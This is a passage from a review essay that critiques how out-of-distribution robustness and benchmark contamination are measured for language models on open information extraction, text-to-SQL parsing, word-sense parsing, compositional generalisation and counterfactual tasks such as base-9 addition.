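A system's worst score on several sentences will be lower than its average even if rewording does no harm. Suppose a system's F1 on each of four sentences varies independently around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, following a normal distribution. The lowest of the four scores will on average be

μ − 1.03σ.

The gap is 0.85σ for a clique of three sentences and 0.56σ for a clique of two. CaRB scores only one sentence from each clique, so its average would be μ. ROBUST would then show a drop of about one standard deviation even though the reworded sentences were no harder than the originals.

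OpenIE4's four scores in the example clique have a standard deviation of 0.19, or 19 points. If that were typical, the metric alone would account for OpenIE4's entire fall of about 20 points. It probably isn't typical, since Qi and colleagues chose the clique to illustrate errors and describe the variance in most cliques as relatively slight. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the metric would account for about half of the fall.

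The simplest way to settle this would be to compare each system's average score on the rewordings with its score on the originals. ChatGPT's answers also depend on which examples are in the prompt, which may partly explain its unusually large fall. To control for this, researchers could run it four times on each original sentence, with different examples, and keep the worst result. Only a further fall on the rewordings would be due to the rewording.

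A worst-sentence score makes sense when missing a fact would have serious consequences. Someone searching contracts for obligations needs a system that finds them however the lawyers phrased them. But then the right comparison is with other systems' worst-sentence scores. Qi and colleagues say that ROBUST and CaRB scores are directly comparable because both describe one sentence at a time, but this overlooks how they selected that sentence.

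The references may also lower scores on the rewordings. The 1,272 CaRB sentences have 5,262 tuples, or 4.1 each. If ROBUST's total includes these, the reworded sentences have only about 3.0 each. A system that still extracted four correct tuples per sentence would lose precision, because one of them would have no match in the reference. This is consistent with the average drops of 20 points in precision and 16 in recall.

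Qi and colleagues contradict themselves on the effect of sentence structure. In the introduction, they say that the variance of scores within a clique grows as the sentences differ more in syntax, but in the detailed analysis they say that it shrinks. They take the shrinking variance as a sign that systems do consistently worse on more varied cliques. Variance alone can't show this, because it is also small when all the scores are high. The average score at each level of syntactic distance would show whether systems do worse.

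### Old sentences in new words

ROBUST's source sentences come from the *Wall Street Journal* and Wikipedia and had been in a public OpenIE benchmark since 2016. Only the rewordings and their tuples were new when Qi and colleagues tested ChatGPT in April and May 2023. If ChatGPT had trained on CaRB and its answers, part of its drop in score on the rewordings could come from recalling the original tuples. The rewordings have since become public too, so they may not be an unseen test for current models.

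The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists ROBUST as a test of out-of-distribution robustness. That label is reasonable for systems such as OpenIE6, because their training sentences resemble CaRB's, but ChatGPT has no obvious reference distribution.

Qi, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering the Task of Open Information Extraction with Large Language Models*, proposed using ChatGPT's own phrasing as the reference. They asked ChatGPT to reword the sentences in a clique, then measured how far each original sentence x was from the results:

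d(x) = (1/m) Σ f(x, x′ₗ),

where x′₁ to x′ₘ are ChatGPT's rewordings of the other sentences in the clique and f measures the difference between two sentences' grammatical structures. In a sample of 256 sentences, ChatGPT's extraction score fell as this distance grew. The method needs only the model's output, so researchers can use it when the training corpus is secret. However, long and complicated sentences may be both harder to extract facts from and further from ChatGPT's usual style, so the distance may not be what lowers the score.

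The paper also tested prompt examples whose structure was close to that of the test sentence. ChatGPT scored 49.1 on CaRB with three random examples and 50.0 with three similar examples from a pool of 50. A pool of 1,272 cut the average structural distance between the examples and the test sentence by more than half, but the score was 49.7. Only a pool of 4,932 sentences, nearly all of ROBUST, gave a clear gain, to 52.7. If similar structure were the main reason for that gain, the large cut in distance with the pool of 1,272 should have helped too.

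With six examples, ChatGPT reached 55.3, practically the same as OpenIE6. The researchers excluded examples from the test sentence's own clique, but the rest were annotated in the same style, so ChatGPT may have been learning the expected format. These are ordinary CaRB scores, so they don't show that better examples make ChatGPT more robust to rewording.

### Correct facts that don't match the reference

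Answer format is a problem for all these tests, especially for models that phrase tuples in their own way. In an example from *CompactIE* (2022), the CaRB scores were 62.0 for one system's tuples and 39.7 for CompactIE's own, more complete set. *RUIE* (2024), which tests a method of choosing prompt examples, reports that a language model's extractions often differ from the correct labels by only a word or two that wouldn't matter to a reader.

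One solution is to list every acceptable phrasing of each fact. *BenchIE* (2021) lists 136,357 tuples for 1,350 facts, about a hundred per fact, and a system's tuple has to match one of them exactly. Lamarche and Langlais (2024), in *BenchIE^FL*, examined 50 of the benchmark's sentences and found that in 26 of them it still rejected at least one valid tuple from the four systems they checked. They wrote new references and a more flexible matching rule, which splits combined facts and ignores punctuation and capitals.

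They then compared benchmark scores with how useful each system's tuples were for finding answers in a passage, answering complex questions and filling a knowledge base. CaRB scores correlated negatively with usefulness in all three tasks (−0.38 to −0.65), while scores on their own benchmark correlated positively (0.50 to 0.94). A drop in CaRB score after rewording may therefore not mean that the tuples are less useful.

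The evidence for this is limited because the comparison covers at most seven systems. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of −0.65 runs from about −0.9 to +0.2. MinIE, an older rule-based system, also strongly influences the results because it did far better than any other system at filling the knowledge base. Lamarche and Langlais scored the first application with their own matching rule, which may have favoured their benchmark. Still, these results give no evidence that CaRB scores predict usefulness.

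### New labels and written guidelines

In ordinary information extraction, unlike OpenIE, someone specifies in advance which entities, relations or events to find, so two datasets can apply different rules to the same text. Annotators counted pronouns as mentions of a person in one set of news articles but not in another. A model given only the label "person" has to guess which rule applies.

In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could follow annotation guidelines it had not trained on. They fine-tuned Code Llama, a language model for programming, on 12 datasets, mostly of news and biomedical text. Each prompt defined the labels as Python classes and included the guidelines as comments. They then tested the model on datasets from other domains and compared it with a version trained without guidelines.

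The guidelines raised average F1 on the new datasets from 42.3 to 55.3. They helped most with ambiguous label names. For "trailer" in questions about films, F1 rose from 0 to 76.4. Sainz and colleagues also found that the guidelines narrowed the gap between labels that appeared in the training data and labels that did not. This is better evidence of generalisation to new rules than ROBUST can provide, because the correct output changes.

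The evaluation was not entirely zero-shot, however. When a dataset had no public guidelines, experts wrote them after looking at its labelled development data, and some of the examples in the guidelines came from its training data. Without those examples the average was 49.9, so they account for about 5 of the 13 points.

Some low scores arose because the annotations did not follow the dataset's guidelines. Under one dataset's guidelines, years count as times, and the model labelled them that way, but the annotators had not. Its F1 for that label was 3.5. Other low scores seem to have arisen because the model kept applying rules from its training datasets. It often labelled political parties as organisations, as those datasets had, although the new guidelines gave parties a separate label.

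*A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs* (Brokman, Ai and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1, without fine-tuning for extraction, came close to fine-tuned systems at finding relations in biomedical text. The datasets already existed, so the models may have seen some of the answers, as with CaRB.

### Robustness tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a broader test than ROBUST, with 12,700 items and 14 kinds of alteration. They used GPT-4 to replace names, change surrounding words or lengthen sentences, and simple programs to add typos and remove capitals. The original sentences again came from existing datasets, seven in this case. The table gives F1 for finding relations, such as where a person lives. KnowCoder is a language model fine-tuned for extraction,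 while the other two models were given ten examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original | Entities replaced | Sentence extended | Typos | Lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowCoder-7B | 84.0 | 57.3 | 80.5 | 76.4 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 32.2 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33.0 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 4.5 |

KnowCoder lost almost 27 points when GPT-4 replaced the related people, places and organisations, but fewer than 4 when GPT-4 only lengthened the sentence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models memorised particular entities and relations during training instead of using the context. This is plausible, especially since KnowCoder lost 33.5 points on one of the two relation datasets and only 9.9 on the other. KnowCoder was still far more accurate than the prompted models after the replacement.

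GPT-4 Turbo's sharp drop in score on lowercase text may be mostly due to formatting. The scorer requires the extracted names to match the text. If the model wrote "Ohio State" where the text had "ohio state", a reader would accept the answer but a case-sensitive comparison would reject it. Rescoring the same answers while ignoring case would show how many relations the model actually missed.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a version of KnowCoder on the altered sentences that were hardest for it. Its performance fell by an average of 5.2 per cent on the altered relation tests, compared with 18.0 per cent for a version without this training. Since the same methods produced the training and test alterations, this shows only that the model can learn to handle familiar alterations. The improvement on other datasets, where average F1 rose from 52.5 to 60.6, is more convincing.

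Newer benchmarks change the documents as well as the wording. *MMUIE* (2026) covers long documents from 34 domains, with 723 entity types and 456 relation types, and reports that even advanced language models did poorly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied extraction from documents whose layout carries information. They found that inadequate annotations created misleading links between inputs and labels, so benchmark scores overstated how well models would do in practice.

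Language models have compared well with specialised tools on messy or varied text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing* (2026), several language models matched or beat GROBID, a standard tool for processing bibliographies, on two collections of references from the social sciences and humanities. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested how well models and tools detect personal data such as names. On text with typos, a Qwen language model had an F1 of 0.869, against 0.659 for Presidio and 0.522 for SpaCy, two older tools. The paper calls this test set out of distribution, but suggests that Qwen did well because its pretraining text contained many misspellings.

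## Semantic parsing: new databases, new word senses and new combinations

A computer can run the output of a semantic parser, which avoids much of the trouble that OpenIE has with correct answers in the wrong words. Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal representation. The most common kind, text-to-SQL, produces queries in the database language SQL. Suppose a database has a table called "singer" that lists each singer's name, age and country. For the question "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?", the right output is

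SELECT DISTINCT Country FROM singer WHERE Age > 20

The database software then finds the singers over 20 and lists each of their countries once.

More than one query can correctly answer a question, so testers usually run the model's query and a reference query and compare the results. Under this measure, called execution accuracy, a wrong query can pass by chance. For example, if the question asks for the distinct countries of singers over 20, leaving out DISTINCT changes the result only when at least two of those singers come from the same country. Test suite accuracy makes such chance passes less likely by running both queries on many copies of the database filled with random data.

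Semantic parsing also suits out-of-distribution tests because researchers can change one part of the task at a time. They can ask the usual kinds of questions about a new database, use a familiar word in a new sense, or combine familiar operations in a new way.

### Termite, a new copy of Spider

The best-known text-to-SQL benchmark is Spider, released in 2018. Its training set has 7,000 questions about 140 databases, and its development set has about 1,035 questions about 20 others, so a parser fine-tuned on Spider is tested only on new databases. Even so, *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) reports that such parsers do much worse on real databases from websites such as Kaggle. The 20 development databases may not be new to a model trained on the web, since they have been public for years along with the questions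 and the correct queries.

To test this, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, made Termite, a matched replica of Spider's development set. It has 202 questions about 10 databases that they wrote by hand and distributed in encrypted form. They matched Spider on the number of tables per database (4.0 against Spider's 4.2), columns per table (5.56 against 5.46) and the share of abbreviated column names (12 against 10 per cent). They also used Spider's four difficulty levels, which depend on the reference query and range from easy queries on a single table to extra-hard ones that may nest one query inside another.

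To check whether people find the two sets equally hard, ten annotators who knew SQL answered 20 questions from each. For each question, they saw a diagram of the database and chose the right query from three options. Their average accuracy was 0.91 on Spider and 0.94 on Termite, so Termite does not appear harder for people. But choosing a query is much easier than writing one, and scores this high could hide a real difference. One of the wrong options was the most similar other query in the same dataset. Spider has about 52 questions per database, compared with Termite's 20, so its wrong options were probably closer to the right answer, which would make Spider look harder than it is.

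The researchers then looked for signs that Spider's databases had been in GPT-3.5's training data. They hid a quarter of the column names in each table, removed the sample data and asked the model to fill in the missing names. It got 33.4 per cent of Spider's hidden names exactly right, but only 13.2 per cent of Termite's. The margin of error on this 20-point gap is about ±19 points, because results varied a lot between databases. GPT-3.5 got every name right for two Spider databases, and without those two the gap shrinks to about 12 points.

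Most of Termite's databases also have Italian names, such as "farmacia" and "voli" (flights). If the column names are Italian too, they would be harder to guess for reasons unrelated to memory, and harder to match with an English question. The human test might not reveal this, because the research team works in Rome and its annotators probably read Italian.

The table gives GPT-3.5's test suite accuracy in per cent, averaged over databases. The margins of error come from the spread of scores between databases. The last two columns give the scores after the researchers removed some of the information about each database.

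| Difficulty | Spider | Termite | Gap (95% margin) | Spider, less information | Termite, less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 74.0 | 16.1 (±16) | 91.1 | 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 67.1 | 10.2 (±19) | 72.7 | 63.7 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 28.3 | 20.5 (±19) | 48.7 | 22.7 |
| Extra-hard | 30.9 | 31.1 | −0.2 (±20) | 29.0 | 29.0 |

The average over the four levels is 61.8 per cent for Spider and 50.1 for Termite, a gap of about 12 points. At an accuracy of about 60 per cent, the margin of error on such a gap would be

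1.96 × √(0.24/202 + 0.24/1,035) ≈ 0.07,

or ±7 points, if all the questions were independent. With a correlation of only 0.05 between questions about the same database, the formula for grouped items widens the margin to ±11 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be quite small or twice as large as it looks.

It is also hard to explain by recalled answers alone. Recall raises scores most on hard questions, yet GPT-3.5 did equally well on the extra-hard questions in both sets. Perhaps it had memorised only the shorter queries, just as small models were worse at reciting long solutions to competition problems. Chance could also have hidden a gap, since Termite has only about 50 questions at each level.

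In their last test, Ranaldi and colleagues removed all the sample rows and the foreign keys, which declare that a column in one table refers to a column in another. A model that has memorized a database doesn't need this information. The average score fell by about 1 point on Spider and 6 on Termite. The researchers conclude that memory plays a crucial role.

That conclusion is too strong for these data. On medium questions, the score fell slightly more on Spider than on Termite. The largest fall, 12 points on Termite's easy questions, amounts to 6 questions out of 50. Those questions need only one table, so the missing foreign keys can't explain the fall, but the missing sample rows might. On hard questions, accuracy changed on only three of Termite's ten databases. It fell from 67 per cent to 0 on one and from 40 to 0 on another, but rose from 0 to 50 on the third. Removing information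 shouldn't help, so the rise gives an idea of how much of these changes is noise.

Ranaldi and colleagues also object to other ways of getting new data. BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark from May 2023, is newer than Spider, but it uses databases from public resources such as Kaggle, and a model may have trained on those databases long before anyone wrote the questions. Hidden test sets about public databases have the same problem. BIRD's questions could still have been unseen when they appeared, since a database's columns don't reveal the right query. But a good score on BIRD is weak evidence that a model can work with a database it has never seen.

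### Rewording the questions

Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *SPENCE*, looked for memorisation without writing a new dataset. They had GPT-5 reword each question in ten ways and ranked the rewordings by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original. They then tested six models on Spider, BIRD and two benchmarks from 2019. Every model lost more than 10 points on the Spider rewordings that differed most, while scores on BIRD hardly changed. The researchers read this as a sign that models have memorised the older benchmarks, though they acknowledge that the benchmarks may differ in ways other than age.

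The way GPT-5 reworded the questions could also explain much of the contrast, because it saw the reference query while it wrote. One BIRD question is about schools under the "Elementary School District", which the database stores as code 52. The reworded question includes "DOC 52", a value the model would otherwise have had to look up. Saparina and Lapata describe Spider's original questions, by contrast, as overly explicit, with direct mentions of tables and columns even where these are unnecessary. A user might ask how long Rylan Goodwin's lesson lasted, whereas a Spider question asks for the total lesson time of the customer with a given first name and last name. Rewording may therefore remove clues from Spider's questions and add them to BIRD's.

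Some rewordings also changed the meaning. In a check of 100 Spider examples, people judged a little over 85 per cent of the rewordings equivalent to the original. If 15 per cent were not, a model with an accuracy of 77 per cent could lose up to 11 points on those alone. Errors were no more common among distant rewordings than among close ones, but 100 examples are too few to rule out a moderate difference. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote the rewordings instead of GPT-5, three models lost only 6 to 8 points on the most distant ones.

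All six models also came out after BIRD, so they could have trained on any of the four benchmarks. A benchmark's age roughly indicates how many copies of it are on the web, but *SPENCE* does not directly measure which benchmarks the models had seen.

### Company databases

Newer benchmarks use databases far bigger than Spider's, like those in large companies. The table's figures come from *BEAVER* by Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024), who have since enlarged the benchmark.

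| Benchmark | Tables per database | Columns per database | Average query length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 5.1 | 25.7 | 22 |
| BIRD | 6.8 | 72.5 | 37 |
| Spider 2.0 | 52.6 | 803.6 | 145 |
| BEAVER | 101.5 | 869.4 | 317 |

*Spider 2.0* (2024) introduced 632 tasks based on real business uses, such as analysing website traffic. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3 per cent of them, compared with 91.2 per cent on the original Spider and 73.0 per cent on BIRD. The new tasks are so much larger that we can infer almost nothing about memorisation from the drop.

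That low score is also out of date. By the end of May 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard for XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* had scored 90.31 per cent on a 547-task version, compared with 23.58 per cent for o1-preview. Both better models and better agents contributed to the improvement. An agent called ReFoRCE raised o1-preview's score to 31.26 per cent and reached 62.89 per cent with OpenAI's newer o3. But XLANG Lab had released the answers to all the tasks in December 2024 so that people could score their own systems. It also published a few reference queries and asked people not to train on them. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training on the test or tuning systems to it.

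Errors in the reference answers make these scores even harder to interpret. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.8 per cent of the examples in this version of Spider 2.0 are faulty, as are 52.8 per cent of those in a 500-question subset of BIRD. Reference queries were public for only 121 of the 547 Spider 2.0 tasks. A system that answered every question correctly would disagree with many faulty references, so it could hardly score 90 per cent. Either the maintainers have since fixed most of the errors or the leading systems have learned to reproduce them. The maintainers have certainly made some fixes. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that they found many tasks had several valid answers and have kept updating the scoring.

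The same problem affects BIRD. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gives scores of 80.04 per cent for Google's Gemini-SQL2, about 72.8 for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. BIRD's leaderboard lists human performance as 92.96. When Jin and colleagues corrected the answers in BIRD's development set, some systems moved by up to nine places in the ranking, so it is unclear whether these three models are in the right order and how much of the gap between them and people is real.

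BEAVER goes further than Spider 2.0 by using databases that were never public. Chen and colleagues obtained three private data warehouses, including one that a university uses to manage its courses and buildings. They collected 254 queries that staff had run and added 8,874 that GPT-5.2 drafted from the same patterns and experts checked. In one example, the user asks about rooms in the "Stata building". The model has to look up the building's key, 32, in another table and match a column called "FCLT_ROOM_KEY" with one called "MEET_PLACE", although the database contains no declared link between them.

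The best system, ReFoRCE with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered 11.4 per cent of the questions correctly. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the 62.9 per cent that ReFoRCE scored on Spider 2.0, but that run used o3, so the two results differ in model as well as benchmark.

Query complexity seems to be a bigger obstacle for models on BEAVER's private databases than the need for private knowledge. ReFoRCE scored an average of 32.0 per cent across seven models on short queries that require private knowledge, such as the building's key. It scored 7.2 per cent on complex queries that require no such knowledge and 5.4 per cent on complex queries that do. Chen and colleagues left out short queries that require no private knowledge, so there is no baseline to show how much requiring private knowledge lowers scores on its own.

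The researchers also gave the models hints: the right tables, the columns that link them, the relevant private facts and a way to split the question into parts. With these hints, GPT-5.2's best score rose from 10.8 to 30.1 per cent. In a sample of 275 answers that were still wrong, almost half had errors in the query's structure or calculations, such as grouping rows incorrectly. These operations are part of ordinary SQL, which is common on the web. A score near 10 per cent is therefore mostly evidence that models struggle with long, exact queries, and only partly that they struggle with unfamiliar databases. Some failures may also be due to the questions, since annotators agreed only about 83 per cent of the time when writing and reviewing them.

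LiveSQLBench, from BIRD's makers, relies on regular updates instead of private data. It began in May 2025 with 270 tasks on 18 databases. As with LiveCodeBench, models may by now have seen those first tasks in training.

### Words in an unfamiliar sense

The Parallel Meaning Bank is a collection of sentences with full representations of their meaning. Its parsers must identify the intended sense of each word, using the numbered senses in the dictionary WordNet. The first sense of the noun "hobby" is a pastime, the second is a toy horse and the third is a small falcon. If a birdwatcher writes about seeing a hobby, the parser should output hobby.n.03.

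A parser that meets a word it hasn't trained on tends to choose the word's first sense in WordNet. The first sense is usually the common one, so the parser can often be right on an ordinary test without understanding the sentence. In *Retrieval-Augmented Semantic Parsing*, Zhang, Meng and Bos (2024) used a challenge set of 500 sentences that a parser would get wrong by always choosing the first sense. Each sentence has at least one word whose intended sense is missing from the 9,560 training examples and is not the first in WordNet.

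They fine-tuned two versions of several open language models. One version received only the sentence, and the other also received the WordNet definitions of every sense of each word in it. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored about the same on the ordinary test without the definitions (90.7) as with them (91.4), but on the unfamiliar senses in the challenge set, the definitions raised its score from 42.5 to 70.4.

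These scores are not percentages of correct senses. The measure, Wu–Palmer similarity, compares two senses s₁ and s₂ by their positions in WordNet's tree of concepts:

similarity = 2 × depth(a) / (depth(s₁) + depth(s₂)),

where a is the most specific concept that includes both. If two senses lie 10 and 8 levels down and meet at level 4, choosing one instead of the other still earns 8/18 = 0.44. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the wrong choices of the model without definitions earned about 0.3 on average. If that is typical, Gemma chose exactly the right sense for about a fifth of the words without definitions and for a little over half with them. This is a bigger improvement than the published scores suggest.

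The definitions could have improved the results in two ways. They may supply a meaning the model hadn't learned, or only the number WordNet gives to a meaning it had learned. For example, a model may have learned that a hobby can be a falcon, but not that WordNet lists this as sense 3. The second probably accounts for many cases, since any large dictionary includes the falcon sense of "hobby" and dictionaries are on the web. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask the model to explain the word in plain English before giving it any definitions.

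Some of the remaining errors are debatable. For "We saw a kite gliding in the sky", the model chose the toy instead of the reference answer, the bird, but the researchers accept that the toy might also fit. Other errors look like real failures. In a sentence about an elegant pen gliding across a lake, "pen" means a female swan, but the model chose the writing instrument even though the prompt included the swan definition.

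### Familiar parts in new combinations

Someone who understands "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the population of Spain?" can also understand "What is the population of the capital of Spain?". Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation and usually test it by splitting an existing dataset in a special way.

Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020) explain the simplest way to test new combinations in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. They replace names with placeholders, so that "How long is the Ohio?" and "What is the length of the Hudson?" have the same query template. A random split can put one of these questions in the training set and the other in the test set, so a parser only has to remember the template. A program split puts all questions with the same template in the same set, so every template in the test set is new.

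They measured the loss in accuracy by the relative gap, 1 − (accuracy on the program split / accuracy on the random split). On four text-to-SQL datasets, their changes to the parser and its training reduced the gap from 84.6 to 62.2 per cent. For a parser that scored 80 per cent on the random split, this would raise accuracy on the program split, which tests new templates, from 12 to 30 per cent.

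CFQ, a set of questions about films and the people who make them, uses a more careful split. Mannekote (2024), in *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models*, describes its two rules. The basic parts, or atoms, should be about as common in the test set as in the training set, while their combinations, or compounds, should differ as much as possible. This way, a low score can't be due to unknown words. One question asks what "was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed", where M1 and M2 stand for names. Its query, in a language called SPARQL, looks for every x₀ that meets four conditions:

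x₀ produced_by x₁; x₁ a art_director; M1 employed x₁; M2 employed x₁.

The training set might contain other questions about art directors and about people who worked for two companies, but few or none that combine these topics in this way.

COGS pairs English sentences with formal representations of their meanings, and its test set contains several kinds of novelty. For example, some test sentences use a noun as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. Others nest clauses more deeply than any training sentence.

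Standard models did badly on CFQ at first. T5-base, a pretrained model from Google, averaged 34.6 per cent on its three splits after fine-tuning on almost 96,000 examples, and a much larger version of T5 reached 49.5. The output format was part of the problem. T5-large, a medium-sized version, rose from 40.9 to 80.2 per cent when it produced a simpler intermediate notation instead of the final query. The new combinations were the same in both cases, so the lower score doesn't only measure how well the model handles them.

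*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) got much better results by prompting Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, without any fine-tuning. The model first breaks the question into a tree of phrases, using a series of prompts. A program then picks solved examples that cover as many of those phrases as possible from a pool of 1,000 training items. Finally, the model translates a series of increasingly long questions, starting with one such as "What was produced by an art director?", with its earlier answers in the prompt each time. It can't translate the phrases separately because their translation depends on context. For example, in "Did M1 star an art director of M0?", "art director" becomes a relation between a person and a film instead of a type of person.

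This method reached 95.0 per cent on CFQ, where the best specialised system had scored 90.9. On COGS it reached 99.2 per cent with a pool of only 89 hand-picked examples. Ordinary few-shot prompting got 80.8 per cent on a sample of 500 CFQ questions, so Codex could handle most of the new combinations from examples alone. The rest of the gain depends partly on the researchers, who worked out how to break the sentences into parts and wrote prompts to demonstrate it.

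CFQ's test combinations are OOD relative to the fine-tuning set, or the pool of prompt examples, because the researchers deliberately separated them, but nobody separated them from Codex's pretraining corpus. The web has many multi-condition questions about films and many SPARQL queries with joined conditions, and CFQ itself was public before Codex existed.

Drozdov and colleagues reject the possibility that test data leaked, because ordinary prompting did worse than their method and the intermediate questions are new. They also replaced the original database's long identifiers with readable names, so Codex couldn't have simply reproduced the published queries. These are reasonable arguments against word-for-word recall, but Codex may still have learned the combinations from CFQ or similar material. If it did, the split no longer tests what its designers intended.

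Mannekote raises the opposite possibility, that formal notation is the unfamiliar part for a model trained mostly on ordinary prose. The survey describes an experiment that turned COGS into questions with answers in plain English. Performance improved moderately on the easier version but hardly at all on the one that required new structures, so unfamiliar notation doesn't explain the whole difficulty.

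### Comparing the three kinds of change

All three designs test whether a parser fine-tuned on a known dataset generalises beyond its training data, but they differ in what a model trained on the web could have learned before the test.

| What changes | Could public text have prepared the model? | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Private database | Not for its codes and column meanings, until someone publishes the data | Supplying the tables, links and facts, but most complex queries still fail |
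| Word sense | Yes, through dictionaries and ordinary use | Supplying the definitions |
| Combination of known parts | Yes, and nobody can easily check which combinations it contains | Splitting the question into steps |

Only the private database guarantees that the model lacks some of the information it needs, so it is the strongest design for testing whether a model can learn unfamiliar facts from the database itself. But SQL's rules are the same in every database, so even BEAVER doesn't test a model on unfamiliar rules, such as those of an invented programming language.

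A private database also doesn't fully explain a low score, as BEAVER's results on complex queries show. Researchers could separate the causes by changing one at a time. For the BEAVER questions that a model gets wrong, they could rename the tables and columns in plain English and keep the query structure the same. If the model then succeeded, the private names would have been the obstacle. If it still failed, they could test it on equally complex queries over a well-known public database. If it failed there too, it would have trouble with complex SQL in general.

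## Rare constructions, unfamiliar rules and unsolved problems

Some tests change the task itself, for example by asking a model to add in base 9 or to play a game without knowing the rules. Tests on a company database change only the tables, and the task is still to write SQL. As with altered versions of old test items, memorised answers rarely help with an unfamiliar task, but a low score may only mean that the new task is harder.

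### Creative sentences and their lookalikes

Linguists call a sentence pattern with its own meaning a construction. One example is the resultative, as in "I brushed my hair smooth", where the brushing makes the hair smooth. English speakers understand this sentence at once, although the usual verb in resultatives is "make". In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models understand constructions that contain unusual words.

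The first experiment used 435 pairs of sentences. The first sentence in each pair came from an existing collection and contained one of eight common constructions, and the second was written from a template. Models had to say how the two were related. For example, "He hammered the metal flat" contradicts "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat". A second experiment used 99 pairs, built on sentences with the same grammatical form as five of the constructions but a different meaning. "I bought the apples fresh" looks like a resultative, as in the hammering example, but the apples were fresh before anyone bought them. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent, with no examples in the prompt.

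| | Creative sentences | Same form, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 |
| o1-preview | 90 | 46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60 | 26 |

The two best models did about as well as people on the creative sentences, so unusual words in a familiar pattern caused no obvious difficulty. The abstract's "performance drop of over 40%" is the difference between the two experiments, and of the three strongest models only o1-preview fell that far. The human scores measure agreement between the researchers, who revised the first set until they agreed on 90 per cent of it. Still, GPT-4o scored 25 points below people on the second set, well outside its margin of error of about ±12 points.

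Rarity doesn't explain that gap very well, because the second set includes everyday sentences such as "I use a mouse with my left hand" and "They're listening to the same podcast". Scivetti and colleagues suggest that models learn the dominant meaning of a pattern from its most common verbs and then apply it too widely. GPT-4o's errors fit this explanation. For example, it answered that "I bought the apples fresh" contradicts the statement that the apples were fresh beforehand. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

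### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks and stated the new rules in the prompt. They describe a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an output under conditions w. For addition, w includes the number base, which is nearly always 10 in ordinary text. A model with a general method for addition should be able to use it when the base changes.

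In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. In 46 + 27, the right column is 6 + 7, which is thirteen, or one nine and four left over, so it gives 4 and carries 1. The left column is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 74, whereas in base 10 it would be 73.

When told to think step by step, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 98.2 per cent of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6 per cent in base 9. It seemed to understand base 9, because it could give the next number after a given one 90 per cent of the time. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 that Python numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, its accuracy at predicting what a program returns also fell, from 73.5 to 24.8 per cent. When they swapped the knights and bishops on a chessboard, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8 to 53.6 per cent, barely better than guessing.

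GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60.2 per cent) and base 16 (74.0), which programmers use, than in base 9. Base 9 is closer to ordinary arithmetic than base 16 is, so this pattern points to practice. Solved examples in the prompt also made a large difference:

| Solved examples | Base 8 (%) | Base 9 (%) | Base 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 |
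| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 |

With 16 examples, the gap in base 9 shrank by about four-fifths, though Wu and colleagues emphasise that some of it remained. In base 8, a single example nearly removed the gap. GPT-4 could evidently carry at eight, but it often failed to do so when given only the instruction.

Small reasoning models can now do some of this without examples. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows one model's correct working for 66 + 50 in base 7. The model turns the unfamiliar task into a familiar one by converting both numbers to base 10, adding 48 and 35, and converting 83 back to 146 in base 7.

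Models still struggle with longer problems. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of sums and products, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every base-10 addition had at least one correct answer. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40 per cent of problems had none, although the prompt explained how to carry. The limit of 10,240 tokens per answer probably contributed, because the average attempt at these problems used 7,391. None of the eight is a leading model, and a model that can run code could solve any of these problems with a few lines of Python.

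### Lack of skill or lack of practice

A model that fails on unfamiliar rules may have no general method, only habits that work under the usual rules. Or it may have a general method but too little practice with the new rules to apply it reliably, like a good driver in a country where people drive on the other side. These two common explanations predict different results when researchers give the model more help.

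| Help given | If the score rises | If it stays low |
|---|---|---|
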